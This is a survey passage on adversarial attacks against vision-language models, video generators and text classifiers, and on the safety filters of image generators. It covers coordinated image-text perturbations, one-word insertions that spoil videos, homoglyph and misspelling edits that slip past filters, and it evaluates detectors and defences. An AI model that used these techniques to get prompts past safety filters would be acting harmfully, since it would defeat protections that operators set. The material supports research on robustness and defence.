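An attacker can change both the picture and the question given to a vision-language model. An image budget usually limits how far each colour value of each pixel may move. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is hard to see.

Two changes that each do damage can cancel out. Suppose the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. Turning either embedding by 30 degrees lowers the similarity to 0.87. Turning both by 30 degrees leaves it at 1 if they turn the same way, but lowers it to 0.5 if they turn in opposite directions. Searching for the picture and caption changes separately cannot reveal which of these will happen.

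Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CoGA*, give an example with a picture of two giraffes and the question "how many giraffes can been [sic] seen". The answer stayed "two" when they changed only the picture, when they only replaced "seen" with "like", and when they made both changes. A coordinated search instead replaced "seen" with "watched" and changed the picture in a different way, and the answer became "one".

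Their image search alters the picture so that its embedding moves away from those of the original picture and the caption. Their text search then generates several candidate wordings and picks one whose embedding is far from the altered picture's but close to the original text's. They tested this on four vision-language models, including CLIP and BLIP, which captions pictures and answers questions about them.

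Wu and colleagues also trace how coordinated attacks developed. Co-Attack was the first to combine image and text changes, and it required full access to the model. Set-level Guidance Attack used a wider variety of matching images and captions in its search so that the changes would transfer better to other models. VLATTACK combined separate changes to each input with a joint search. The Transferable MultiModal attack used both the similarities and the differences between the image and text.

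Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, combine coordination with universal changes. Their method, Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy (MMAS), looks for one image change δᵥ and one text change δₜ that make a model give a chosen reply, such as "I am sorry", to many pictures and questions:

minimise the mean of −log P(y | v + δᵥ, t + δₜ) + λR

P is the probability of the chosen reply y, v is a picture, t is the embedding of a question, and R is a term meant to make the two changes reinforce each other. An ablation on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, removes one part of the method at a time to measure what each contributes. The results are similarity scores between the model's reply and the target reply, not success rates.

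| Changes | Average over four tasks | General questions about the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Text only | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| Image only | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Both, without joint optimisation | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| Both, with joint optimisation | 0.872 | 0.854 |

On average, the text change had about as much effect as the image change. For general questions, the image change alone had no effect, but adding the text change nearly doubled the score. Even without joint optimisation, the two changes together worked better than either one alone, so they can cancel each other, as in the giraffe example, but do not always do so.

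These figures warrant caution for several reasons. The text change is a vector of length at most 0.5 added to the question's embedding, so an attacker could not type it into a chat window. The settings list two different image budgets, 8/255 and 16/255. The term R is the size of the product of the two gradients, and minimising it would push the gradients towards right angles, but Fang and colleagues say it aligns them. In the main tests on one set of photographs, MMAS also beat the better image-only method by exactly 0.050 on all four tasks for three of the four models. Separate measurements are rarely so regular, so the results need independent replication.

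### Text changes against video generators

Text-to-video models work much like text-to-image models but also have to produce motion. In December 2025, Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, tested whether changing a few words could spoil their output. Their objective is the drop in a video's score:

maximise f(G(T)) − f(G(T′)), with T′ at least a set similarity to T

G is the video generator. The score f is either the fit between the video and the original prompt or the amount of motion in the video. They used two kinds of edit:

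- **Synonym swaps.** The search finds the most influential words in the same way as Gao and colleagues' search, then replaces up to three with synonyms from a dictionary database. This took about 34 videos per prompt on ModelScope.
- **One-word insertion.** The search puts each of 64 random words at the front of the prompt and keeps the most damaging one.

The table shows how many points the fit fell. On this scale, 100 points correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.364, so a 25-point fall is about 0.09 in cosine similarity.

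| Model (text encoder) | Fit before | Synonym swaps | One inserted word | Earlier attack on the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope (CLIP) | 81.1 | −24.4 | −25.1 | −3.3 |
| CogVideoX (T5) | 79.8 | −27.1 | −24.7 | −2.8 |
| Open-Sora (T5) | 80.1 | −25.6 | −30.1 | −2.4 |
| HunyuanVideo (Llama) | 83.0 | −24.2 | −21.4 | −0.8 |

Adding "diffuser" to the start of a prompt about a cyclist in a busy city removed both the cyclist and the bicycle from CogVideoX's video. When the search targeted motion, inserting one word cut ModelScope's motion score from 45.2 to 3.4 and Open-Sora's from 67.9 to 5.5. HunyuanVideo was more resistant, which Li and colleagues attribute to its rewriting of the prompt, but its motion score still fell from 72.1 to 42.2.

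In the tests on ModelScope, replacing the first word with a random one lowered the fit by only 4.0 points, but replacing the most influential word lowered it by 21.6. Deleting that word lowered the fit by 21.8 points, and moving it lowered the fit by 7.9. Inserting a word lowered the fit by 20 to 25 points wherever it was placed in the prompt. Trying more candidates for insertion increased the effect, from 11.9 points for the best of 8 words to 25.1 for the best of 64.

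Part of that last increase may come from selection alone. The search keeps the video with the lowest of 64 scores, and that same score is the reported result. Because scores vary between videos, the lowest of 64 would be low even if the edits had no effect. A useful control would be the lowest score among 64 videos made from the unaltered prompt with different starting noise.

The last column of the table helps show whether an attacker can save effort by scoring embeddings instead of outputs. It gives results for QueryFreeAdv, an attack designed for Stable Diffusion that adds five characters chosen to move the text embedding. On ModelScope, its three versions moved the embedding by cosine distances of 0.14 to 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the inserted words, but the fit hardly fell. The distance an embedding moved had almost no correlation with how much worse the video became (rank correlations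 of 0.01 to 0.08).

So distance in embedding space was a poor guide here. Gao and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion also suggested that the direction of movement matters. But the two attacks differ in what they add as well as in how they choose it. QueryFreeAdv adds meaningless characters, while the other attack adds a real word, often a noun that names a new object. A fairer comparison would choose among the same 64 words, once by embedding and once by video.

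### What the attacker needs, and what transfers

| Method | Access needed for the search | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer | The model's scores or embeddings for each candidate | Characters |
| HotFlip | Weights and gradients | Characters or words |
| Universal triggers | Weights and gradients | A few added tokens |
| LinkPrompt | Weights and gradients of the base model, but not of the version adapted to a task | A few added tokens |
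| CoGA | The image and text encoders | Pixels and words |
| MMAS | Described as queries only | Pixels and a vector added to the text embedding |
| T2VAttack | The finished videos | Words |

MMAS needs more access to the model than its description suggests. Fang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the model's confidence scores, but their objective uses the probability of the target reply. The method also adds a vector to an embedding, which requires access to the model's internals.

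An attack that needs only finished outputs can work against a closed service, but it can be slow. Li and colleagues report that HunyuanVideo can take up to 50 minutes to make one video at its highest quality. At that rate, testing 64 words would take more than two days. They used two-second clips at lower resolution instead.

An attacker can avoid these difficulties by searching on an open model and using the result on a closed one. This is most likely to work when the two share a component, such as CLIP's image encoder, which Wu and colleagues note is part of LLaVA. For text-only models, Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers transferred to other models on every task they tried. Xu and Wang report transfer from RoBERTa, an open language model, to Llama 2 and to GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model.

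For vision-language models, Fang and colleagues developed their changes on LLaVA and tested them on three commercial systems. They report success rates of 41.3 per cent on Gemini 2.0, 37.9 per cent on GPT-4o and 49.6 per cent on Claude 3.5, compared with at most 8.5 per cent for an earlier method. The three systems are now several generations old. Users of a commercial system also cannot add a vector to its text embedding, so the rates are better evidence that image changes transfer between models than that text changes do.

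Typed text has the advantage that anyone can enter the same words into any model. But Li and colleagues searched separately for each video generator, so their results don't show whether a word that spoils one model's videos would spoil another's.

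## How large can a change be before the meaning is lost?

An edit limit restricts only how much of the spelling changes. An attacker may also need the altered text to keep its meaning and evade a detector.

### Three conditions and a goal

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe an attack on a text model as a goal plus a list of constraints. Applied to a trigger token, the attacker starts from a text T and looks for an altered text T′ that changes the output in the intended way and meets three conditions:

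- **d(T, T′) ≤ k.** The distance d between the texts is at most the perturbation budget k.
- **m(T, T′) ≥ τ.** The score m measures how much of the meaning survives, and τ is the lowest acceptable value.
- **s(T′) < a.** The score s measures how suspicious the text looks to a detector, and a is the level that raises the alarm.

The permitted texts are those that meet all three conditions. Lowering k, raising τ or lowering the alarm threshold a can only remove texts from this set, so none of these changes can make the best available attack more effective. How much they weaken it depends on whether the most effective texts fail the stricter condition, which only experiments can show. Lowering a also makes more ordinary prompts raise the alarm, which limits how low the defender can set it.

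How large a change can be depends on whether a person or a model must still interpret T′ as T. If the attacker wants to spoil a picture without the user noticing, a person must read T′ as T while the model interprets it differently. If someone alters a word to get past a filter, the change must be large enough that the filter doesn't catch T′ but small enough that the image generator still draws what T describes. For a planted trigger, the limit also depends on how many variants of the trigger activate the backdoor.

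### Four changes to one prompt

Here are four ways to change one word in "a beautiful cat on a sofa". The entries for the model and the detector are expectations based on how tokenisers and spell-checkers work, not measurements.

| Change | Edits | The reader | The model | A detector that checks the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" to "car" | 1 | Sees a correct word with a new meaning | Receives another familiar token and draws a car | Finds no error, though the scene is unusual |
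| "cat" with a Cyrillic "a" | 1 | Sees no change | Receives different tokens | Can flag the mixed alphabets |
| "beautiful" to "beautful" | 1 | Sees a typo and reads the same meaning | Receives pieces that it may or may not recombine | Can flag the spelling, but also flags honest typos |
| "sofa" to "couch" | 4 | Sees a different word with the same meaning | Receives another familiar token, probably with a similar embedding | Finds no error |

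Edit distance ranks "couch" as the largest change, although it probably does the least harm. Counting changed words scores all four changes equally. A measure of visual difference would score the Cyrillic letter at zero, while the distance between embeddings might score it well above "couch". No limit on any one of these measures allows all the harmless changes and excludes all the harmful ones. *ProTIP* (2024), which tests image generators on random typos, gives the similar example of "a red ball" and "a red bell".

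Together, the three conditions rule out all the candidates. A budget of one edit removes "couch", the meaning condition removes "car", and a spell-checker removes the other two. Raising the budget to four edits brings "couch" back, but a cat on a couch is the picture the user wanted, so this change doesn't achieve the attacker's goal. A real search has thousands of candidates, and some may meet all three conditions, but avoiding a misspelling often means changing the meaning.

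How much meaning has to survive also depends on the task. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English. Many nouns in a film review can change without affecting whether a classifier should label it positive, but almost every noun and adjective in an image prompt matters.

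Gao and colleagues illustrate this with two word-swapping attacks designed for text classifiers, which turned the image prompts "a red ball" into "a red field", "a white cat" into "a green cat" and "a wooden chair" into "a wooden chairwoman". A generator that draws a green cat when given "a green cat" has made no mistake, so Gao and colleagues left word swaps out of their study. Some of the fall in fit that Li and colleagues found with synonym swaps in video prompts may likewise come from prompts whose meaning had changed, despite the search's similarity limit.

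### The rule against new words

Some researchers exclude such cases with a semantic constraint that forbids any edit that creates a new English word in the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues credit this rule to Chanakya and colleagues (2024), who found that changing one character can turn one word into another and so make the image generator draw a different object.

The rule blocks "car" and allows both "beautful" and the Cyrillic "a", as intended. But it also blocks "couch", even though that keeps the meaning, and it would block "a read ball", one of Gao and colleagues' sound-alike examples, because "read" is a different English word. It allows "a red bll", even though a reader could take "bll" for "ball", "bell" or "bull".

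This stricter condition on meaning makes the attacker's texts easier to detect. Apart from changes to punctuation or case, most edits that meet it produce strings that are not in the dictionary, which a spell-checker is designed to find.

Whether researchers applied the rule also affects how to read their results. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied it when they attacked image search and image generation, so edits like "cat" to "car" don't explain why CLIP found the right picture less often. They did not apply it when they tested how well CLIP sorted news texts by topic. Some edits in that test may have created new words, although changing one word seldom changes the topic of a news story. The rule also matters when developers train encoders on altered texts.

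### When the meaning condition becomes stricter

Morris and colleagues tested how stricter requirements for preserving meaning affect TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks on reviews. Ten crowd workers compared each altered review with its original and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. An altered review passed if its average rating was at least 4 ("agree").

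TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one attack, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike", and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, although negative is arguably the correct label for the new text.

The team then adjusted TextFooler's limits to match people's judgement. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts, and added a grammar checker. The last column of the table shows the success rate when they dropped only the limit on word similarity.

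| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after | Success without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Business reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% | 52.9% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% | 69.8% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% | 82.7% |

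Most of the original success thus depended on replacements that were not close synonyms. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset.

The stricter attack was also harder to notice. When crowd workers judged whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2 per cent of the time with the original attack and 58.8 per cent with the stricter one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The first figure corresponds to a detection rate of 57 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent. The stricter attack therefore preserved the meaning better and aroused less suspicion, but it succeeded less often. This may be partly because it changed 11 per cent of the words instead of 19 per cent.

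The study also shows why published success rates are hard to compare. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its limits were laxer. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, with 12.0 against 10.6 per cent under the strict limits and 95.0 against 91.1 per cent under the loose ones.

### A larger test with human readers

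Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about nine word-swapping attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts one at a time, and judged whether each was positive or negative, how clear it was and whether a computer had altered it. They then read four more altered texts, first alone and then next to the originals, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the meaning had stayed the same.

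| Texts | Labelled correctly | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

The paper reports that people would put 28 per cent of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11 per cent of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

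BAE and CLARE show how an attack can look natural but lose the original meaning. Both use a language model to propose words that fit the surrounding text. "Good" and "bad" fit many of the same places in a review, so a fluent replacement can reverse the opinion. Only FGA aroused less suspicion, yet people labelled the BAE and CLARE texts correctly only slightly more often than chance.

Texts changed by FGA looked the least suspicious and kept the most meaning. However, FGA had an advantage because it changed at most 20 per cent of the words, while most other attacks changed up to 40 per cent. Across all attacks, texts with more changed words looked more suspicious, were less clear and kept less of their original meaning. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people labelled the text correctly, perhaps because one badly chosen word is enough to reverse an opinion.

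Participants suspected 87 per cent of the altered texts that they rated "not clear", but only 26 per cent of those they rated "very clear". They were less good at locating the changes, identifying 45 per cent of the altered words in the texts they suspected.

These results apply to word swaps in English reviews of at most 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, which may not match what attacks produce in practice. They left out character edits, reasoning that people easily spot them and spell-checkers can reverse them. This is true of a misspelling like "beautful", but readers can't see the difference when a Cyrillic "a" replaces a Latin one.

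Similar doubts apply to a more recent attack, TextGrad (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which uses gradients to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. It fooled a standard classifier of film-review sentences 93.5 per cent of the time. However, according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, *TextGrad* reported that 56.5 per cent of its own attacks changed the meaning. If that share applied to the successful attacks on this classifier, only about 41 per cent of attempts would have fooled it and kept the meaning.

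Hou and colleagues also found that TextGrad's success rate on the same classifier rose from 31.6 per cent when it could change up to 5 per cent of the words to 56.8 per cent with a limit of 10 per cent and 93.5 per cent with a limit of 25 per cent. In a 20-word sentence, these limits are one, two and five words.

### Can a program measure meaning?

Rating every candidate by hand would be far too slow, so a search needs an automatic score for m. The usual choice is the cosine similarity between embeddings. Some studies use the straight-line distance instead, but Morris and colleagues show that the two are equivalent for vectors of length 1:

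‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the vectors u and v. A minimum similarity of 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows about 0.45.

On ordinary sentence pairs, similarity scores agree fairly well with human ratings. Morris and colleagues cite correlations of 0.78 and 0.87 for two encoders. An attack is a harder test because it searches for texts that pass the similarity check and still change the output, so it will find any pair that the encoder wrongly treats as equivalent. Most of the text also stays the same, which keeps the similarity high even if the one changed word reverses the meaning. This helps explain why Morris and colleagues needed a threshold as high as 0.98. That value is specific to their encoder and can't be assumed to work for another.

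Word embeddings have a further problem with typos. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), which alters prompts as a defence, uses word-embedding distance to limit both its synonym swaps and its random character edits. This distance makes sense for synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", but a fixed list of word vectors may have no entry for a typo such as "beautful", in which case there is no distance to measure.

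#### Judging CLIP with CLIP

The choice of encoder matters even more when the model under test contains the same one. *ProTIP* uses CLIP to decide which typos keep the meaning and tests image generators only on those. Suppose that a generator's text encoder E is also the judge of meaning. The test then admits T′ only if

cos(E(T), E(T′)) ≥ τ

If the encoder gives "beautful" a very different embedding from "beautiful", the similarity is low and the test discards the typo as a change of meaning, although a person would call it a failure of the model. As τ approaches 1, the test discards every text whose embedding differs from the original's, so the generator looks robust whatever its weaknesses.

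Using CLIP to score the pictures is a smaller problem if the score uses the original text. Gao and colleagues guided their attack with one CLIP model and scored the pictures with a higher-resolution version of it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked larger CLIP encoders and scored with a smaller one. Both scores used the original prompt, but related CLIP models may still misjudge pictures in the same way.

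Gao and colleagues' human judges were a useful independent check on the pictures, but they did not say whether the altered prompt kept its meaning. The researchers assumed that it did, because their edits imitated human errors.

#### Fluency is a different property

Many studies also report perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each given the tokens before it, the perplexity is

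exp[−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ]

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4 each give a perplexity of 2.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 give about 33, because one very unlikely token raises perplexity sharply. This makes perplexity a stricter test of naturalness than LinkPrompt's average probability, which is higher for the second pair.

Perplexity is still a poor measure of meaning. "A photo of a car" is about as fluent as "a photo of a cat", although the meaning has changed. The misspelled "a beautful cat" is less fluent than the correct spelling but means the same. Perplexity is more useful for the third condition, as an estimate of how odd a text looks.

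Hou and colleagues made fluency part of the search in their attack, TextGrad. Its attack loss is max(Z₀ − Z₁, 0), where Z₀ is the classifier's score for its original answer and Z₁ is the highest score for any other answer. The loss reaches zero as soon as the answer changes, so the search can then focus on fluency. On the film-review sentences, TextGrad's texts had an average perplexity of 266, compared with 287 to 431 for the five other attacks in the paper's main comparison. But more than half of TextGrad's attacks changed the meaning, according to the figure that Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite.

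#### What human ratings depend on

People are the best judges of what a text means to people, but their answers depend on what they are asked. Morris and colleagues found that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if the sentences share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so they asked directly whether the meaning had been preserved. Even then, only about five of ten workers, on average, chose the same point on the rating scale.

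How people judge an altered text also depends on whether they can see the original. When participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues read altered texts alone, they reported grammar errors in 24 per cent of those from BERTAttack, the lowest rate of the nine attacks. When another group of texts appeared next to the originals, participants said that BERTAttack had added errors to 55 per cent, the highest rate. Another attack, CLARE, went from the highest rate to the lowest. A user who sees only the altered prompt may therefore judge it quite differently from a rater who can compare it with the original.

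In a sound test for image prompts, people would judge both the altered text and the resulting picture. An encoder unrelated to the tested model could first filter the altered prompts, using a threshold set from human ratings.

### What strong detection would imply

So far, we have treated the detector as a score with an alarm threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it is to detect altered inputs than to classify them correctly.

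In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. An ordinary classifier cannot reject inputs, so to be robust it must correctly label every input within ε of x.

A robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Given an input x̂, which may have been altered:

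1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it doesn't reject, and use the label of that input.

Suppose that x̂ is an altered version of x and lies within ε/2 of it. The search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whatever input x′ the search finds, the distance from x is at most

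d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust at distance ε and didn't reject x′, so its label for x′ must be correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2. It is inefficient because step 2 may have to search an enormous number of inputs. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives an inefficient detector robust at ε.

The proof only requires that the distance between two inputs is never greater than the distance through a third, which is true of edit distance. A detector robust at two character edits would therefore give a classifier robust at one. For the 40-character caption in the previous section, step 2 would search fewer than 8,000 texts, which is slow but possible. With a detector robust at four edits, it would search about 30 million texts. A detector robust at only one edit implies nothing new, because the proof halves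 the distance and edits come in whole numbers.

Edit distance also limits how robust any detector can be. "A photo of a cat" and "a photo of a car" are both ordinary captions, one edit apart. A detector that is robust to any single edit of the first must either reject the second or label it "cat", and both would be errors. Tramèr describes a similar case, a detector for handwritten digits with claimed robustness to changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

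A semantic constraint removes this conflict but also invalidates the proof. Under the rule against new words, an attacker may change "cat" to "ct". The search in step 2 could then find "cut", which is one edit from "ct" but not a permitted alteration of "cat". The detector's guarantee for "cat" doesn't cover "cut", so the classifier could give the wrong label. The reduction therefore applies directly to claims about all edits within a budget, but is only a rough guide for claims about edits that keep the meaning.

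Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors of altered images. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he estimated the robust accuracy from

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate + ordinary error rate)

The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. For example, the claimed accuracy of one detector was 75 per cent at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30 per cent at that distance. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of the detector.

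This doesn't prove the claims false, since an inefficient classifier might be that much better. Tramèr thinks such a classifier is unlikely, because the evidence suggests that training data limits robustness more than computing power does. Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit his result. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 per cent at a distance of 4/255, and one detector had 37 per cent at 8/255.

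The same check works for text. Suppose a detector for a news classifier is said to catch 95 per cent of all alterations of up to two characters, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and the classifier has an ordinary error rate of 5 per cent. Together they would have a robust accuracy of at least 88 per cent, which implies that there is a classifier with at least 88 per cent accuracy after any single-character edit. The specially trained CLIP encoders of Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached about 63 per cent on news texts after one chosen edit. A gap this large would be a good reason to test the detector with an adaptive attack before believing the claim.

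## Can filters and text encoders be made to withstand altered wording?

To deal with altered wording, the operator of an image generator can use a filter to check and block prompts, or repair the text before the model processes it. Developers can also train the text encoder to give altered text the same embedding as the original.

### What each kind of filter checks

Suppose that a service doesn't want its generator to draw umbrellas. It could use one of these filters:

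- **A word list** blocks any prompt that contains "umbrella". It misses "brolly" and "umbrela", because neither is on the list. If it also matches parts of words, a list containing "cat" will block "cathedral".
- **A text classifier** learns from examples of allowed and forbidden prompts. It can learn that a brolly is an umbrella, but it has its own tokeniser, and a misspelling may split into pieces that it rarely met in training.
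- **An embedding-based filter** works on the output of the generator's own text encoder. It can catch any wording that the encoder places near "umbrella". It misses wording whose embedding lies elsewhere but still produces an umbrella.

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches. They had a language model write prompts containing forbidden concepts, and a safe version of each prompt without the concept. They then made two altered sets, one replacing the concept with a synonym and the other replacing it with a string optimised to give the prompt almost the same CLIP embedding as before. The table shows the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly, for 145 concepts absent from Latent Guard's training data. Half of the prompts were safe, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

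| Filter | Original wording | Synonyms | Optimised strings | Change in detection rate (synonyms, strings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% | −83, −80 points |
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% | −20, −28 points |
| Similarity of BERT embeddings | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% | −29, −45 points |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% | +2, +23 points |
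| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% | −9, −10 points |

Liu and colleagues don't give separate detection and false-alarm rates, but the last column can be calculated from their accuracies. All three tests used the same safe prompts and thresholds, so each filter's false-alarm rate stayed the same. Any change in overall accuracy therefore came from the unsafe half of the prompts, where accuracy changed by twice as much.

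The word list was the best filter for the original wording but was no better than guessing once the wording changed. The language model caught more of the optimised strings than of the plainly worded prompts, perhaps because meaningless text looks suspicious.

Latent Guard combines a list with embeddings. It adds a small attention layer to the generator's text encoder and blocks a prompt if, for any concept c on the list,

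1 − cos(h_c, h_p) < γ

Here h_c is the vector for the concept c, h_p is the prompt's vector, with extra weight on the tokens related to c, and γ is the threshold. Training moves each unsafe prompt towards its concept and moves the safe version away. Training without the safe versions reduced the chance that a random unsafe prompt scored as more suspicious than a random safe one from 91 to 61 per cent for synonyms.

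An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining, but the filter's accuracy depends on what the list covers. On a public collection of prompts, using a random tenth of the list lowered accuracy from 79.4 to 54.8 per cent.

The optimised strings were also a favourable test for Latent Guard. They affect the generator because their CLIP embeddings are close to those of the original prompts, and Latent Guard measures that closeness. *AEIOU* (2024), a later defence paper, warns that a defence that withstands one family of attacks may not withstand prompts made by a different mechanism.

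### Later filters and their false alarms

GuardT2I, another early defence, uses a language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into ordinary text and then checks that text. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared it with commercial filters, an open-source classifier and their own method, SafeGuider. SafeGuider feeds the end marker's vector to a small neural network, which scores the prompt's safety from 0 to 1.

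The ranges below cover several collections of harmful prompts. Some use indirect wording, and others contain added strings that mean little to a person. The false-alarm rates come from two collections of ordinary photo captions.

| Filter | Detection rate, indirect wording | Detection rate, added strings | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three commercial text filters | 1–81% | 17–98% | 0.2–4% |
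| Open-source text classifier | 52–93% | 85–100% | 29–35% |
| GuardT2I | 66–94% | 82–99% | 48–73% |
| SafeGuider | 95–99% | 99–100% | 0.2–0.7% |

The wide ranges support the warning in *AEIOU*, since the same filter could catch most of one collection and almost none of another. The commercial filters rarely blocked ordinary prompts but missed most of the indirectly worded ones in four of the five collections. GuardT2I caught more, but in this test it also blocked about half of one set of ordinary captions and nearly three quarters of the other. A different threshold might have given a better balance between catching harmful prompts and allowing ordinary ones.

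SafeGuider was better on both counts, but Qi and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and their test data may have made the task too easy. The ordinary prompts were photo captions, while many harmful ones were written in the style of image-generator users, with artists' names and lists of keywords. A network could therefore score well partly by distinguishing the two styles. A harder test would use harmless prompts from image-generator users. Qi and colleagues also counted every prompt in the harmful collections as unsafe, so passing an ambiguous prompt counted as a miss even if the resulting picture would have been harmless.

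*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) shows how much the choice of test prompts matters. A keyword detector clearly beat the other filters on this benchmark, whereas Liu and colleagues' word list failed as soon as the wording changed. The same team developed the keyword detector and the benchmark, which probably helped the detector. The text classifier was good at finding sexual and politically sensitive prompts but poor at finding requests for copyrighted content.

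#### Counting altered pictures as errors

When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it removes tokens until the safety score is at least 0.8, while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original embedding. It then generates a picture from what is left instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues can therefore report that every ordinary prompt produced a picture, but a picture that leaves out part of the prompt may still be an error.

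*InGuard* (2026) measures how many safe requests a system disrupts, which it calls benign disturbance. It counts a request as safe if both the prompt and the unfiltered picture are safe, and as disrupted if the system blocks it or changes it so much that the picture no longer fully matches the prompt. This leaves out prompts that sound risky but produce safe pictures, the ones a filter is most likely to block by mistake.

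The same work defines the safety rate as the share of all requests that the system blocks or answers with a safe picture. A system that blocked everything would have a safety rate of 100 per cent, so the rate means little unless it is read alongside the benign disturbance.

### When the filter and the generator disagree

A filter misses an altered prompt when it classifies the text as safe and the generator still draws the forbidden subject. Suppose umbrellas are forbidden and someone types "umbrela". If the generator's encoder recovers the original meaning from the pieces of the misspelled word but the filter's encoder doesn't, the filter allows the prompt and the generator draws an umbrella. In the opposite case, the filter blocks a prompt that would not have produced an umbrella.

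Using the generator's own encoder for the filter reduces this gap but doesn't close it. SafeGuider checks only the end marker's vector, while Stable Diffusion's image network also receives the vectors of the other tokens. For FLUX.1, which has two encoders, Qi and colleagues had to retrain SafeGuider's network to work with T5. If a language model rewrites the prompt, the filter also needs to check the rewritten version, because the generator receives that text.

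Checking the finished picture avoids the problem of altered wording, but the service has to generate the picture first, and image filters also make mistakes. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the two image filters performed worse than the keyword detector and the text classifier.

Combining filters reduces misses but adds false alarms. If two filters miss 20 and 30 per cent of harmful prompts and their errors are independent, 6 per cent get past both. With false-alarm rates of 2 and 3 per cent, the pair would block about 5 per cent of ordinary prompts. In practice, filters often fail on the same prompts, so combining them usually prevents fewer misses than this.

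### Repairing the text before anything processes it

Cleaning the prompt once and sending the same cleaned text to both the filter and the generator can also reduce the gap. If only the filter receives the cleaned text, it may approve a prompt that differs from the one the generator uses.

Unicode normalisation converts different codes for the same text into one standard form. The simplest version, NFC, joins a letter and a separate accent into a single character where one exists, so both encodings of "é" become the same. NFKC also replaces many typographic variants with ordinary characters, such as turning the full-width "ｃａｔ" used in East Asian typography into "cat".

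Neither version changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters. Repairing homoglyphs therefore requires a separate table of lookalike characters.

| Step | What it repairs | What it leaves | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Two encodings of the same accented letter | Lookalikes and misspellings | Very little |
| NFKC | Full-width letters, joined letters and other variants | Lookalikes and misspellings | Distinctions such as "x²" and "x2" |
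| Replacing lookalikes | A Cyrillic letter in an English word | Misspellings | Words in other scripts |
| Spelling correction | "beautful" | "car" typed for "cat" | Names, dialect and invented words |

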